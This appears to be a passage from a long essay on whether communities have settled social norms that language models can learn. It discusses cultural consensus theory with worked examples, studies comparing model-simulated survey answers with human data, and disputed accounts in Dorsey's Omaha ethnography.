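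Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would copy irrelevant habits. They took eight rules it had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit itself for the rule. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing etiquette and missed a ban on using the bottom door. Choosing rules the model had already mastered made the test easier, but the result suggests that stronger models need not copy everything they see.

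The models still invent rules. When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final descriptions into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the actual norm. The best of four training methods raised a small model's score on rules it hadn't seen from 0% to 13.7%, but left it almost as poor as before at learning from other characters' behaviour.

Models respond better when a sanction is explicit. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) simulated group chats in which members reacted whenever the tested model broke an unstated norm. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84.3% of these reactions, compared with 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across all six models, the rate was 80.4% when members criticised the behaviour directly and 61.4% when they mocked it with parody. The sanction in the debate experiment was silence, which gives a model even less information than parody does.

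*SCENE* also reports a result that closely resembles shallow adaptation. Models followed a norm of informal address 99.3% of the time, but a norm of formal address only 64.3% of the time. The two norms were equally definite, so the models' own casual habits must explain much of the difference.

### What a fixed rule can settle

Even strong models still made errors when the norm was fixed and members enforced it every time. So failures in real communities don't necessarily come from unsettled norms. The large gap between small and strong models also fits the view that today's models are limited, although Wynn and colleagues doubt that scale alone will close the gap.

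The newcomer's small size doesn't seriously weaken this conclusion, because larger models did the rewriting in the best modules and Li and colleagues found similar failures in Claude Opus 5. A better objection is that these experiments test a different skill. The newcomer had to learn a meaningless rule on the spot, whereas a model that advises a visitor to Kano draws mostly on what it learned in training. A model could be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other.

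It is also unclear whether the invented rules are social norms in Bicchieri's sense. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that matching behaviour doesn't establish a norm without shared expectations. The debate's members followed the rule because their prompts told them to, and the newcomer could comply just to get the answers. This matters little for whether the rule was determinate, since every message either followed it or broke it, but it matters more for predicting how models would handle norms that people care about.

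Real communities are easier for a model in one respect, because their norms often have a purpose it can guess, but they enforce them much less reliably. In the debate, a single "No response." proved that the newcomer had broken the rule. Suppose instead that forum members ignore 60% of messages that break a rule and 20% of those that follow it. A message that breaks the rule is then only three times as likely to be ignored. A newcomer who starts with even odds that a certain kind of message breaks the rule would need to have three messages of that kind ignored in a row to reach odds of 27 to 1.

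A model's failure to adapt to an invented norm also isn't evidence that real communities have settled norms. To find out whether people in Kano agree about second helpings, researchers need evidence from people in Kano.

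## Testing whether a community has one set of answers

People in Kano would probably give conflicting answers if asked what a guest should do about a second helping. Kano might have no norm on the matter, or it might have one that some people know poorly. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities from the pattern of agreement between individuals, but not from an average of their answers.

Anthropologists have long faced this problem, because informants often contradict one another and the ethnographer doesn't know the right answers or who knows them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a way to estimate both from the informants' replies alone. The method, called cultural consensus theory, also tests whether there is a single set of answers.

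### Working out an answer key from agreement

The theory treats an interview like an exam for which nobody has the answer key. It assumes that the same key applies to all the informants, that they answer independently, and that each has a fixed competence, D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question on the topic. Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses. On yes/no questions, a person with a competence of 0.8 knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so they get 90% right.

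Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ both know an answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. They therefore agree on a share m of the questions, where

m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

Rearranging this gives

2m − 1 = D₁D₂

The left side is their agreement corrected for chance, which is 0 if they agree on half the questions and 1 if they agree on all of them. With L possible answers instead of two, the corrected agreement is (Lm − 1)/(L − 1). It equals the product of the two people's competences, and anyone can calculate it without the answer key.

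Suppose three people, A, B and C, answer a long list of yes/no questions about hospitality. A and B agree on 78% of them, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 71%. The corrected agreements are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The square of A's competence is the product of the two corrected agreements that involve A, divided by the third. This is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so A's competence is 0.8. B's is then 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and C's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

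The competences determine how much each person's answer should count. For yes/no questions, the best weight for a person with competence D is the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 2.20 for A, 1.73 for B and 1.39 for C. If A answers yes and the other two answer no, the combined weight for "no" is 3.12 against 2.20 for "yes", and the probability that the answer in the key is "no" is about 72%.

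Data from three people can't test the assumptions, because three agreements are just enough to calculate three competences. A fourth person, E, adds three agreements but only one unknown competence. If E's competence is 0.5, the agreements with A, B and C should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If E agreed with B and C at those rates but with A at only 0.10, no set of competences would fit, and a large enough mismatch would be evidence against a single key.

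Romney and colleagues checked the method against known answers by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Estimates of the students' competence based only on their agreement with one another correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answers. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers and missed the other because most of the students wrongly believed that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus.

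The method can't distinguish shared error from shared knowledge. This matters less for social norms than for films, because if everyone in a town believes the others expect guests to accept a second helping, the norm exists.

The wording of the questions matters more. Romney and colleagues designed the method for shared beliefs, not personal preferences. Questions about private opinion could make a community look divided even when it has a norm, as in the example of the uncle in debt.

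### When there is more than one key

Real answers never fit the equations exactly, so researchers measure how well one key accounts for all the agreements. They put the corrected agreements in a square table, with a row and a column for each person, and calculate the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one independent pattern accounts for, and the largest corresponds to the strongest pattern.

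If everyone shares one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. Romney and colleagues wanted it to be several times as large, and the usual rule is now at least three times. Each person's value on the strongest pattern estimates their competence, and all these values should be positive.

Consider ten people who each have a competence of 0.8. The table below shows the results for four ways in which they might share or not share a key. (Each person's entry with themselves is the square of their competence, 0.64.)

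| The ten people | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Values on the strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share one key | 6.4 | 0 | All positive |
| Two blocs of five, unrelated keys | 3.2 | 3.2 | No single strongest pattern |
| Blocs of eight and two, unrelated keys | 5.12 | 1.28 | Eight positive, two zero |
| Two blocs of five, opposite keys | 6.4 | 0 | Five positive, five negative |

When a community splits into two equal blocs with unrelated answer keys, members of different blocs agree only by chance. Each bloc produces its own pattern of agreement, so the two largest eigenvalues are equal and the community clearly fails the test.

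The test can miss smaller blocs. With eight people in one bloc and two in the other, the ratio is 4, so the group passes even though a fifth of its members follow different rules. If everyone were equally competent in their own bloc's rules, the test would miss any bloc smaller than a quarter of the group. The estimated competence of that bloc's members would be near zero, as if they knew nothing about their own culture. Anthropologists have long disputed whether such people are ignorant or simply dissent, and the eigenvalues can't distinguish the two.

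A split between two opposite answer keys is easier to miss. If half the group says yes wherever the other half says no, a single pattern accounts for all the agreement and disagreement, so the ratio is as large as it would be under perfect consensus. The split shows only in the negative values. A large ratio is therefore evidence of a shared key only if the values are also positive.

### Contagion, and hot and cold remedies

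Weller had earlier asked people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 to sort 27 diseases by whether they are contagious and by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share beliefs about hot and cold remedies just as they share beliefs about contagion.

Romney and colleagues found that only the beliefs about contagion passed the test. For the 24 people who sorted diseases by contagion, the strongest pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, a ratio of nearly 9. All 24 people had positive values, and the average competence was 0.82. For the 23 people who sorted diseases by remedy, the two strongest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values.

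The negative values could have meant that the town had two groups with opposite beliefs, so Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 12 people whose values were positive. The two strongest patterns among these people accounted for 24% and 22%, which meant that they did not share a key either. The researchers concluded that people in the town had no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine.

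So a community can agree about one question on its diseases and not about another, which is a problem for anyone who tests language models against published descriptions of a culture. A developer who took an answer key for hot and cold remedies from the older literature would have marked models wrong for departing from a consensus these townspeople did not have.

Even on contagion, which passed the test, people did not agree about every disease. All 24 said that measles is contagious and that arthritis is not, but they split 14 to 10 over tonsillitis. Romney and colleagues nevertheless classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Giving everyone the average competence of 0.82 roughly reproduces this figure for tonsillitis. Each answer then multiplies the odds in its favor by about 10, so the majority's lead of four multiplies them by about 10,000.

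That confidence depends entirely on the assumption that tonsillitis has an answer in the key and is no harder than the other diseases. If that were true, people with a competence of 0.82 would be wrong 9% of the time, and the chance that 10 or more of 24 would be wrong about tonsillitis is about 2 in 100,000. Tonsillitis was far more likely a harder case, or one the town had not settled. Romney and colleagues advise against relying much on the inferred answer to any single question.

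Passing the test is evidence that a community has settled answers on a topic in general, but a particular case can still be unsettled. If a model has to give one verdict per case, its developer also has to look at how evenly people divide on each case.

### Forty sets of ratings

Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, built a model that estimates how many keys best fit a set of ratings and which key each person follows. In all 40 datasets they tested, the best fit used more than one key, and the average was 4.8. In 23 of the datasets, at least half of the people followed the same key.

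These results seem to favour the obstacle view, but none of the datasets concerned how people ought to behave. In 33 of them, people gave first impressions of computer-generated faces, rating how trustworthy, smug or outdoorsy each one looked. The other seven contained ratings of how funny jokes were, how effective various people would be as leaders, how healthy foods were, and how risky technologies and activities were. People who disagree about whether a face looks smug may still share firm expectations about guests.

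The respondents also did not always form a community. The joke ratings came from 5,000 internet users whom the researchers drew at random from a larger set, so it is hardly surprising that they had no common standard.

The number of keys also exaggerates how divided people were, because Gürkan and Suchow counted every key that had at least one follower. They report the entropy of each division too, which is low when nearly everyone follows the same key. Ratings of how old a face looked had two keys, but the entropy of 0.03 implies that fewer than 1% of people followed the less common one. The entropy for ordinary people's ratings of how healthy foods are implies that roughly nine in ten shared a key. Ratings of humour had 12 keys, and people were divided much more evenly among them.

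Allowing several keys often improved the predictions only modestly. On average across the 40 datasets, the model explained 33% of the variance in ratings of new items with one key and 41% with several. For humour, it explained 27% with either one key or 12.

Some apparent disagreement may come from how people use a rating scale. One person may rate every leader between 40 and 60 out of 100, while another ranks the leaders in the same order but uses the whole range. The model normally estimates how each person uses the scale. When Gürkan and Suchow assumed that everyone used it the same way, the leadership ratings needed only one key instead of six or seven, and the explained variance fell only from 35% to 31%. The evidence that people had different ideas of leadership therefore depends partly on whether the model lets scale use vary between people.

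If the different keys for leadership are real, a developer would find them hard to use, because respondents' demographics did little to explain who followed which key. Telling a model about a user's background might therefore not help it choose the right one.

### Sixty simulated answers per country

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare language models with World Values Survey respondents from ten countries on 146 questions in 12 domains. For each country, they put the questions to ten models using six prompts, most of which asked how someone from that country would answer. This gave them 60 sets of simulated answers. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen, all much weaker than current models.

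They estimated a consensus answer to each question separately for the models and for the people, and counted how often the two matched after rounding. They also calculated what share of the variation in each group's answers the strongest pattern explained. A larger share for the models would mean that their answers resemble one another more closely than the people's do. The table gives the results for half of the domains, with the differences in percentage points.

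| Domain | Matching answers, ethnically uniform countries | Matching answers, ethnically mixed countries | Models' share minus people's, uniform | Models' share minus people's, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −30.5 | −3.1 |
| Ethical values and norms | 49.5% | 33.7% | −21.6 | −10.1 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8.2 | +13.9 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15.0 | +20.2 |
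| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12.1 | +22.8 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +17.6 | +16.7 |

Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns:

- **No consensus.** On happiness in the ethnically uniform countries, the models failed to form a coherent view where people had one.
- **Invented consensus.** On science and economic values, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on different answers.
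- **Exaggerated consensus.** On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the people's consensus answer but were more uniform than the people.

The most common result was some form of exaggeration. The models' answers were more uniform than people's in ten of the 12 domains in the ethnically mixed countries and in eight in the ethnically uniform ones. Larger models generally produced a stronger consensus than small ones, so being larger did not obviously make the simulated populations more realistic.

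Part of this exaggeration comes from how the questions were worded. Survey respondents gave their own answers, while most prompts were about how someone from the country would answer. A model with perfect information about the Netherlands might reasonably give the most typical Dutch answer every time, and 60 such answers would be nearly identical. The 60 sets of answers also came from only ten models, five of them versions of Qwen, so they weren't independent in the way the theory requires.

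The result was reversed for ethical values and norms, the domain most relevant to shallow adaptation. People's answers had more of a common pattern than the models' answers, by about 10 points in the mixed countries and 22 in the uniform ones. This gives the limitation view some support, because the models' incoherence can't simply reflect incoherence among the people. But the smallest models did especially badly in this domain and may account for much of the gap.

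The matching scores are hard to compare between domains because the questions use different scales. Questions about corruption have four possible answers, and averages on a four-point scale tend to round to 2 or 3, so even unrelated averages will often match. Questions about science have ten possible answers, and an estimate that is off by one counts as a complete miss. Some of the difference between 88% for corruption and 48% for science could come from the scales.

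The models did worst relative to people on the happiness questions, which ask how often respondents or their families have gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. These questions have little to do with norms or even with happiness. Respondents in a rich country may answer alike because few of them go hungry, rather than because they share a rule that they expect one another to follow.

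### Who counts as one culture

Pothugunta and Lalor call five of the countries single-culture (Japan, the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany) and five multi-culture (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). They base these labels on the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, not on the consensus test. In figures from around 2000, that probability ranges from about 1% in Japan to 66% in Peru.

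Ethnic make-up is a doubtful substitute for the test. Japanese people may disagree deeply about migration, and Peruvians of different backgrounds may agree about corruption. Akaliyski and colleagues found that ethnic groups explained very little of the variation in values after accounting for nations. Grouping countries by ethnic make-up also made little difference to Pothugunta and Lalor's results. After a correction for testing 12 domains, the gap in uniformity between models' and people's answers differed significantly between the two groups of countries only for happiness, and the share of matching answers did not differ significantly in any domain.

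The way they calculated competence is a more serious problem. They took the absolute value of each respondent's score on the strongest pattern. The calculation can return the whole set of scores with every sign reversed, and the safe remedy is to reverse them all together. Making only the negative scores positive hides the people who disagree with the majority.

Suppose six people answer 9 out of 10 to some questions and 2 to others, and four people answer the opposite. The six get positive values and the four get equally large negative ones, so all ten look equally competent after the change of sign. On a question where the six answered 9 and the four answered 2, the weighted consensus would be 6.2, which rounds to 6. A model that answered 6 would match the supposed consensus even though nobody gave that answer. A model that consistently contradicted the majority could also appear to be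 a competent member of the community, because its negative value would become positive.

This is a realistic possibility, since nearly half of the Guatemalans had negative values on hot and cold remedies. Those values were one of two signs that they had no shared key. The other was the small gap between the leading eigenvalues, but that gap can be large even when a community is split in half, as the example of opposite keys showed. The shares of variation in the table above don't reveal such a split either.

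Pothugunta and Lalor did not publish the people's own test results, including the ratio of eigenvalues for any country or the number of countries that passed. They give only the differences between the models and the people, from which one can sometimes work out a minimum for the people. On ethical values and norms, for example, the people's share in the uniform countries must have averaged at least 21.6%, because the models' share can't be below zero. That minimum doesn't settle whether those countries passed, since the Guatemalan data on remedies failed even though their strongest pattern accounted for 23%.

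The human survey data therefore don't yet show how often countries have one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor could have tested this directly for each of the 120 combinations of ten countries and 12 domains. If a combination failed the test, that still wouldn't prove that the country lacks a norm, because the survey mostly asks people about their own opinions and experiences.

### Simulated citizens who agree

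One study did report the ratios, but for simulated people. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) aimed to bring a model's moral preferences closer to those of a country without training the model. They had one model play four personas from the country, using prompts based on the World Values Survey. Three personas represented younger, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represented the country as a whole. The personas then answered 310 dilemmas about whom to spare in a car crash.

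The researchers applied the consensus test to the panels of 20 countries, using two models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Countries that passed | Median ratio of first to second eigenvalue | Dilemmas on which the four disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20 of 20 | 23.3 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 20 of 20 | 22.2 | 10.9% |

The ratio for real people's beliefs about contagion in the Guatemalan town was only about 9. The comparison is rough because ratios depend on the numbers of people and questions. Still, it would be surprising if the populations of 20 countries agreed more about who should be killed in a crash than one town did about whether measles is contagious.

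Dao-Sy and colleagues used the test to check that the four personas were not unrelated caricatures, and they took the remaining disagreements as a sign that the personas had not all converged on one view. These are sensible checks on their method, but passing the test is weak evidence about the country. The theory assumes that respondents answer independently, and all four personas are the same model, so they can agree because they share its habits, whatever the people of the country think.

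Running one model four times would produce almost the same agreement if it gave its usual answer except for a random slip 2.5% of the time. Any two runs would agree on about 95% of the dilemmas, as often as two personas did when run on the smaller Qwen model. The four runs would pass the test even if the country didn't exist.

The researchers' checks suggest that much of the agreement did come from the models. When they replaced each country's profile with that of the most dissimilar country available, the average distance from real people's preferences rose by only 0.8% for the smaller model and 5.4% for the larger one. The right profile gave better results than the wrong one in only 10 or 11 of the 20 countries. They also compared the answers for each country with the real preferences of a different, randomly chosen country, and on the whole the match was no worse.

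Both Qwen models are small and old, so stronger models might produce personas that differ more realistically. But even a stronger model, used to test whether a community has a norm, can produce agreement that doesn't exist in the community. The test can't identify which countries have settled norms if every simulated country passes it.

Interviewing a few real people can be enough to find a community's answers, but checking that the community has only one set of answers takes more. According to Romney and colleagues, nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given yes/no question correctly with 99% confidence. That calculation assumes a single set of answers. If a fifth of a community follows different rules, a random sample of nine will include at most one of them 44% of the time, and one dissenter among nine looks much like someone who doesn't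 know the rules.

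## Omaha informants who contradicted the ethnographer

Someone who contradicts everyone else in a survey may not know the rules, or may be an expert. In *Omaha Sociology* (1884), the missionary J. Owen Dorsey described the life of the Omaha, a people in Nebraska who then numbered about 1,100. He checked much of what he heard with Joseph La Flèche, a former head chief, and Two Crows, a chief of the Hañga clan. When they rejected something that another Omaha had told him, Dorsey usually printed both versions. This happened so often that the book's index lists Two Crows as "passim", meaning throughout.

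The contradictions are a problem for anyone who wants a language model to answer as a member of a community would. If well-placed Omaha could not agree on what the Omaha did, a model may have had nothing definite to match.

### A disputed feast

The Omaha had ten clans, most of them divided into subclans. One dispute was over how the Deer-head clan named a baby on the fifth day after its birth. A member of the clan, whom Dorsey calls Lion, said that the whole clan gathered for a feast, which everyone except the baby's own subclan could eat. La Flèche and Two Crows said that the family invited only one person, an old man from the baby's subclan, who painted spots on the child and named it.

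According to Lion, a Deer-head man from another subclan should attend and may eat, but according to the other two he isn't invited. It isn't obvious whom to believe. Lion was describing his own clan, while Two Crows belonged to a different one. But Two Crows's daughter and one of his brothers had married into the Deer-head clan, so he may have known its customs well. Dorsey adds that the second version is close to the custom of the Osage, a related people, which is weak evidence about the Omaha.

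Many of the other contradictions are less of a problem for the idea of a shared culture:

- **A claim about the weather.** A man who had helped at the spring ceremony for the thunder god said that the rain always stopped when it ended. La Flèche and Two Crows asked how anyone could stop the rain.
- **Different questions.** La Flèche and Two Crows counted two subclans in one clan, its chief counted three and Lion counted four. Dorsey concluded that the first two men were counting only the divisions that mattered for marriage.
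- **Different peoples.** A traveller had written around 1820 that the Omaha betrothed many girls in infancy. La Flèche and Two Crows said that this was a custom of the Kansas, another related people.
- **Behaviour and custom.** On the reservation of the neighbouring Ponka, Dorsey saw several young men waiting for a girl. He learned that they meant to chase her and that whoever caught her would marry her. La Flèche and Two Crows insisted that this was not a regular Ponka custom, which is compatible with what Dorsey saw.

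Sometimes the two men said only that they had never heard of a practice, or that it might exist. Dorsey recorded these replies separately from denials, so a reader can tell disagreement from ignorance.

Other disputes affected the standing of the people involved. The chiefs smoked two sacred pipes when they made decisions for the tribe. La Flèche and Two Crows said the pipes belonged to the Hañga clan, which had appointed the Black Shoulder clan to look after them. The chief of the Black Shoulder clan said his clan had owned them first. Dorsey doubted this claim, but Two Crows was not a neutral witness, since he was a Hañga chief.

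### Sapir's second thoughts

Edward Sapir worried about such cases in *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (1932). When one informant gives an unusual account of the world's origin, the anthropologist has to decide whether it is a private fantasy or an elaboration of a belief the whole community shares. Sapir wrote that anthropologists hope such cases are too rare to spoil their science. Savage Minds' *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (2014), a summary of the essay, explains that anthropologists often relied on only one or two key informants to learn what a whole people believed.

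Sapir returned to the problem in "Why Cultural Anthropology Needs the Psychiatrist" (1938). He recalled his shock, as a student, at reading that Two Crows denied something Dorsey had just reported. Dorsey seemed to have left his readers to separate truth from error. Sapir later decided that Dorsey had been ahead of his time, because the Omaha were individuals who could differ even about matters on which anthropologists assumed every member of a society must agree.

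Sapir suggested that Two Crows is in some sense never wrong, because a dissenter can persuade others and so turn a private view into a custom. Dissenters can change customs this way, but that doesn't make them right at the time. If Two Crows had persuaded Deer-head families to invite only one old man, his description would have become correct, but it could still have been false when he gave it. Sapir's remark is better evidence that norms can change than that they are indeterminate. He concluded that anthropologists should pay attention to individuals, which doesn't depend on the Omaha having had no customs.

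In *Two Crows Denies It*, Barnes compares the early accounts of Omaha kinship with how later scholars interpreted them. He finds a large gap between Omaha society and the scholarship about it, and offers an interpretation meant to be more realistic. That aim makes sense only if there were facts about Omaha kinship that scholars could get wrong.

### The case against settled norms

To judge a case on a community's behalf, a model has to identify, at least roughly, who belongs to the community, who can speak for it and what its shared culture implies about the case. Philosophers and social scientists have raised doubts about all three. Together, these doubts are the best theoretical argument for the obstacle view.

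In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, Michele Moody-Adams (1997) rejects the idea that cultures are integrated wholes with sharp boundaries. She argues that before anyone can report a people's moral rules, someone has to decide which members have the authority to state them, and members may disagree about that too.

La Flèche shows how awkward this decision can be. He was a Ponka by birth, and according to Dorsey a stranger could not belong to any Omaha clan. Yet he became a head chief of the Omaha and was chief of the Elk clan until 1865. He opposed the yearly ceremony of greasing the tribe's sacred pole, and when he lost a leg, the old men said this was his punishment. An ethnographer who treated La Flèche as an authority on ritual might describe a different Omaha culture from one who listened only to the old men.

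Seyla Benhabib (2002) argues in *The Claims of Culture* that observers tend to see a culture as a coherent whole, while participants know it through stories that they share but also contest. She denies that any description of a group's culture can be uncontroversial. The dispute over the sacred pipes fits her account, because each clan's story supported its own claim to authority. A model that repeated either story as the Omaha view would be supporting one clan's claim over the other's.

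"Culture in Action", by the sociologist Ann Swidler (1986), describes culture as a tool kit of symbols, stories, habits and skills that people use to build different ways of acting. She notes that readers can find a Bible passage to justify almost any act, and that traditional sayings often come in pairs that give opposite advice. In the earlier example of an uncle in debt whose nephew asks for school fees, the nephew might quote a proverb about helping family and the uncle one about paying debts first, both from the same culture.

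If all this is right, a better model might not give better verdicts, though it could still describe the disagreement accurately. It would have more of the competing stories and more proverbs on both sides to draw on, but none of these would settle which side to take.

Moody-Adams mainly argues against moral relativism, and Benhabib against policies that treat minority cultures as uniform and fixed. Swidler wants to explain how culture affects what people do. None of them argues that communities have no norms. The obstacle view needs an additional premise, that people often also disagree about what others in the community expect of them.

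### Disagreement without indeterminacy

People can disagree about a question that has an answer. Lion may have been wrong about the feast, or La Flèche and Two Crows may have been. The two accounts may also describe different periods or families.

A rule can be clear even when nobody knows exactly how to follow it. Omaha law required the chiefs to say certain words before the keeper of the sacred pipes opened their bag. When visitors from another tribe came in 1878, none of the seven chiefs remembered the words, but they ordered the keeper to open the bag anyway. He was reluctant to break the law but gave in. La Flèche's son Frank, who told Dorsey the story, had no doubt that opening the bag without the words broke the law.

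This reply works less well for norms than for ordinary facts. How many people attended a particular feast doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But on Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists only if enough members have the relevant expectations. If half the Deer-head clan expected everyone to attend and half expected only one old man, there would be no fact about which half was right. Three witnesses can't show whether the clan was divided this way. The statistical test for a shared answer key could give some evidence, but it requires separate answers from many more people.

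A community can also have clear norms even when its members dispute others. Dorsey reports that an Omaha man had to marry outside his clan, and he records no one denying it. He also lists eight marriages over four generations of Two Crows's family, all between people from different clans. The lack of a denial is weak evidence on its own, because much of Dorsey's information about kinship came from La Flèche and Two Crows, who were unlikely to deny their own account. The marriages are better evidence, although Two Crows may have supplied that list too.

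Another apparently settled rule was that a man did not speak to his wife's mother. Dorsey once watched a Ponka chief enter a schoolroom, notice his mother-in-law, throw his blanket over his head and leave. But a man could sometimes ask his mother-in-law for information if his wife was away and nobody else could pass on the question. This exception clarifies what the rule required. A model asked whether an Omaha man in 1880 should chat with his mother-in-law could therefore be right or wrong.

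### Arguments and shared upbringing

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to expect disagreement even in a healthy tradition. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes a living tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. Hospital staff, for example, may argue about what good medicine is. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he adds that such arguments start from some fundamental agreements, which the participants may revise as they argue.

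In both accounts, the naming ceremony takes place on the fifth day, someone paints spots on the baby, and the baby's subclan has a special role. The witnesses disagreed about who came and who could eat.

This pattern gives the obstacle view some support. A shallow answer could get details like the spots right, while the guest list and the rule about eating concern how people should treat one another. If communities generally agreed about decoration and disagreed about obligations, that would help explain why models adapt only shallowly. But the rules about marriage and mothers-in-law also impose obligations, and Dorsey reports no dispute about their main requirements. One ethnography can't show which pattern is more common.

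In "Rethinking Culture", the political philosopher Alan Patten (2011) proposes that people share a culture if they grew up under a common set of formative influences, such as institutions and practices, that differed from the influences on other people. They may respond to this upbringing in very different ways, and disagree with each other, yet still belong to the same culture.

Patten's account partly answers the objection about boundaries by giving researchers a reason to treat people as one community despite their disagreements. But the boundary may still be blurred. La Flèche, for example, spent his boyhood among the Ponka and later became an Omaha chief.

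The account also leaves open what the community's norms are. Two sisters who grew up in the same house can disagree about whether their uncle must pay the school fees. Knowing who shares an upbringing can help a researcher in Kano decide whom to interview, but the researcher still has to interview them.

### Checking whether the boundary matters

Researchers can check whether the answer to a question about a community's norms depends on who counts as a member. If it doesn't, they don't have to settle who belongs. A norm is determinate on a question if every reasonable way of drawing the community's boundary and weighting its members gives the same answer.

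Consider a hypothetical religious community with 60 observant members and 40 lapsed ones, and a rule against working on holy days. Suppose that 90% of the observant members and 20% of the lapsed ones approve of the rule. That makes 54 + 8 = 62 people out of 100. If a norm requires the approval of at least two-thirds of the community, the answer depends on who counts:

| Who counts | People who approve | Share | Norm? |
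|---|---|---|---|
| Observant members only | 54 of 60 | 90% | Yes |
| Observant members and 30 lapsed members | 60 of 90 | 66.7% | Yes, just |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 | 62% | No |
| Lapsed members only | 8 of 40 | 20% | No |

(The second row assumes that 20% of the 30 lapsed members approve.)

Giving some people more weight can also change the result. Suppose each observant member counts as one and a third people, perhaps because they do more to enforce the rules. The 54 observant members who approve then count as 72, and with the 8 lapsed members who approve, they make 80 out of a weighted total of 120. That is exactly two-thirds, so this modest change turns a "no" into a "yes".

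Now suppose that 95% of the observant members and 85% of the lapsed ones approve of a rule against interrupting a funeral. Any mixture of the two groups will have an approval rate between 85% and 95%, so the rule counts as a norm however many lapsed members the researcher includes. In general, the researcher doesn't need to decide whether groups whose membership is in doubt belong to the community if they all fall on the same side of the threshold as its core.

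This test depends on what counts as "reasonable". If researchers could exclude everyone who rejected a rule, every rule would have unanimous support. They therefore have to decide who belongs to the community without using people's answers about the rule, relying instead on grounds such as upbringing, attendance or whether people call themselves members. Even these grounds can be contentious, because a strict believer may think that someone who works on a holy day should no longer count as a member.

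The threshold is also partly arbitrary. With a threshold of 60% instead of two-thirds, the whole community in the example would have a norm against working on holy days. Researchers should therefore also check whether small changes to the threshold change the answer.

They also have to decide what to count. The example counts approval because it is simple, but the relevant evidence for a social norm in Bicchieri's sense is what members think others do and expect. A test of private approval would miss the norm in the example of the uncle in debt.

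A model can still be useful when the answer depends on where a community's boundary is drawn. It can give a visitor both answers, that most observant members would object to working on a holy day and most lapsed members would not. It can also prompt the visitor to specify which group they will be staying with, since the narrower question may have a settled answer even if the broader one doesn't.

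But if few people in any of the groups care about a rule, there is no norm, however we reasonably draw the community's boundary. The answer is settled, so a model that invents a rule in this case makes a mistake that a better model could avoid.

The Omaha rule of marrying outside one's clan would probably pass this test whether or not researchers counted La Flèche and others who had given up some of the old ceremonies. Researchers couldn't apply the test to the naming feast, because nobody knows how many Deer-head families would have agreed with Lion.

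### Critics of cultural alignment

Pothugunta and Lalor's study of simulated survey answers starts from a common anthropological definition of culture as a shared system of meanings, values and practices. Recent critics of work on language models reject or qualify this picture, often with arguments like Benhabib's. The critics' arguments mix two claims. The first is that culture is hard to encode, because what people know about it doesn't fit easily into text, labels or survey scores. The second is that there is nothing determinate to encode. Only the second supports the obstacle view, since a better method might solve the first problem.

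Most of Orlowski and colleagues' arguments support the first claim. They point out that people follow their culture largely by intuition and struggle to spell out its rules, so text contains only traces of it. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement but mean different things. A model may find it hard to tell them apart, but there is normally a fact about whether someone winked. Orlowski and colleagues also compare representing a culture to drawing a globe on a flat map, which always distorts the globe even though the globe has a definite shape.

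They set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must represent a sufficiently narrow cultural context, be able to produce answers with layers of cultural meaning, and fit its answers to the context and intent of the user's prompt. These are mostly demands on models and their developers, and none requires a community's members to agree more than they do now.

Orlowski and colleagues come closer to the second claim when they conclude that cultural alignment is meaningful only in individual interactions, and that users give an answer its cultural meaning. This is plausible for a story or a greeting, which succeeds partly by seeming right to the reader, but less so for advice about other people. A visitor may find a model's advice about second helpings culturally convincing, follow it and offend the host, whose expectations existed before the visitor read the answer.

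Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, seems to go further. She argues that values emerge through social practice and do not exist as "extractable properties", and she criticises the assumption that developers can infer values from behaviour and optimise for them. But something that emerges through practice can still be definite. Words, for example, get their meanings from how people use them, and a dictionary can still be right or wrong about those meanings.

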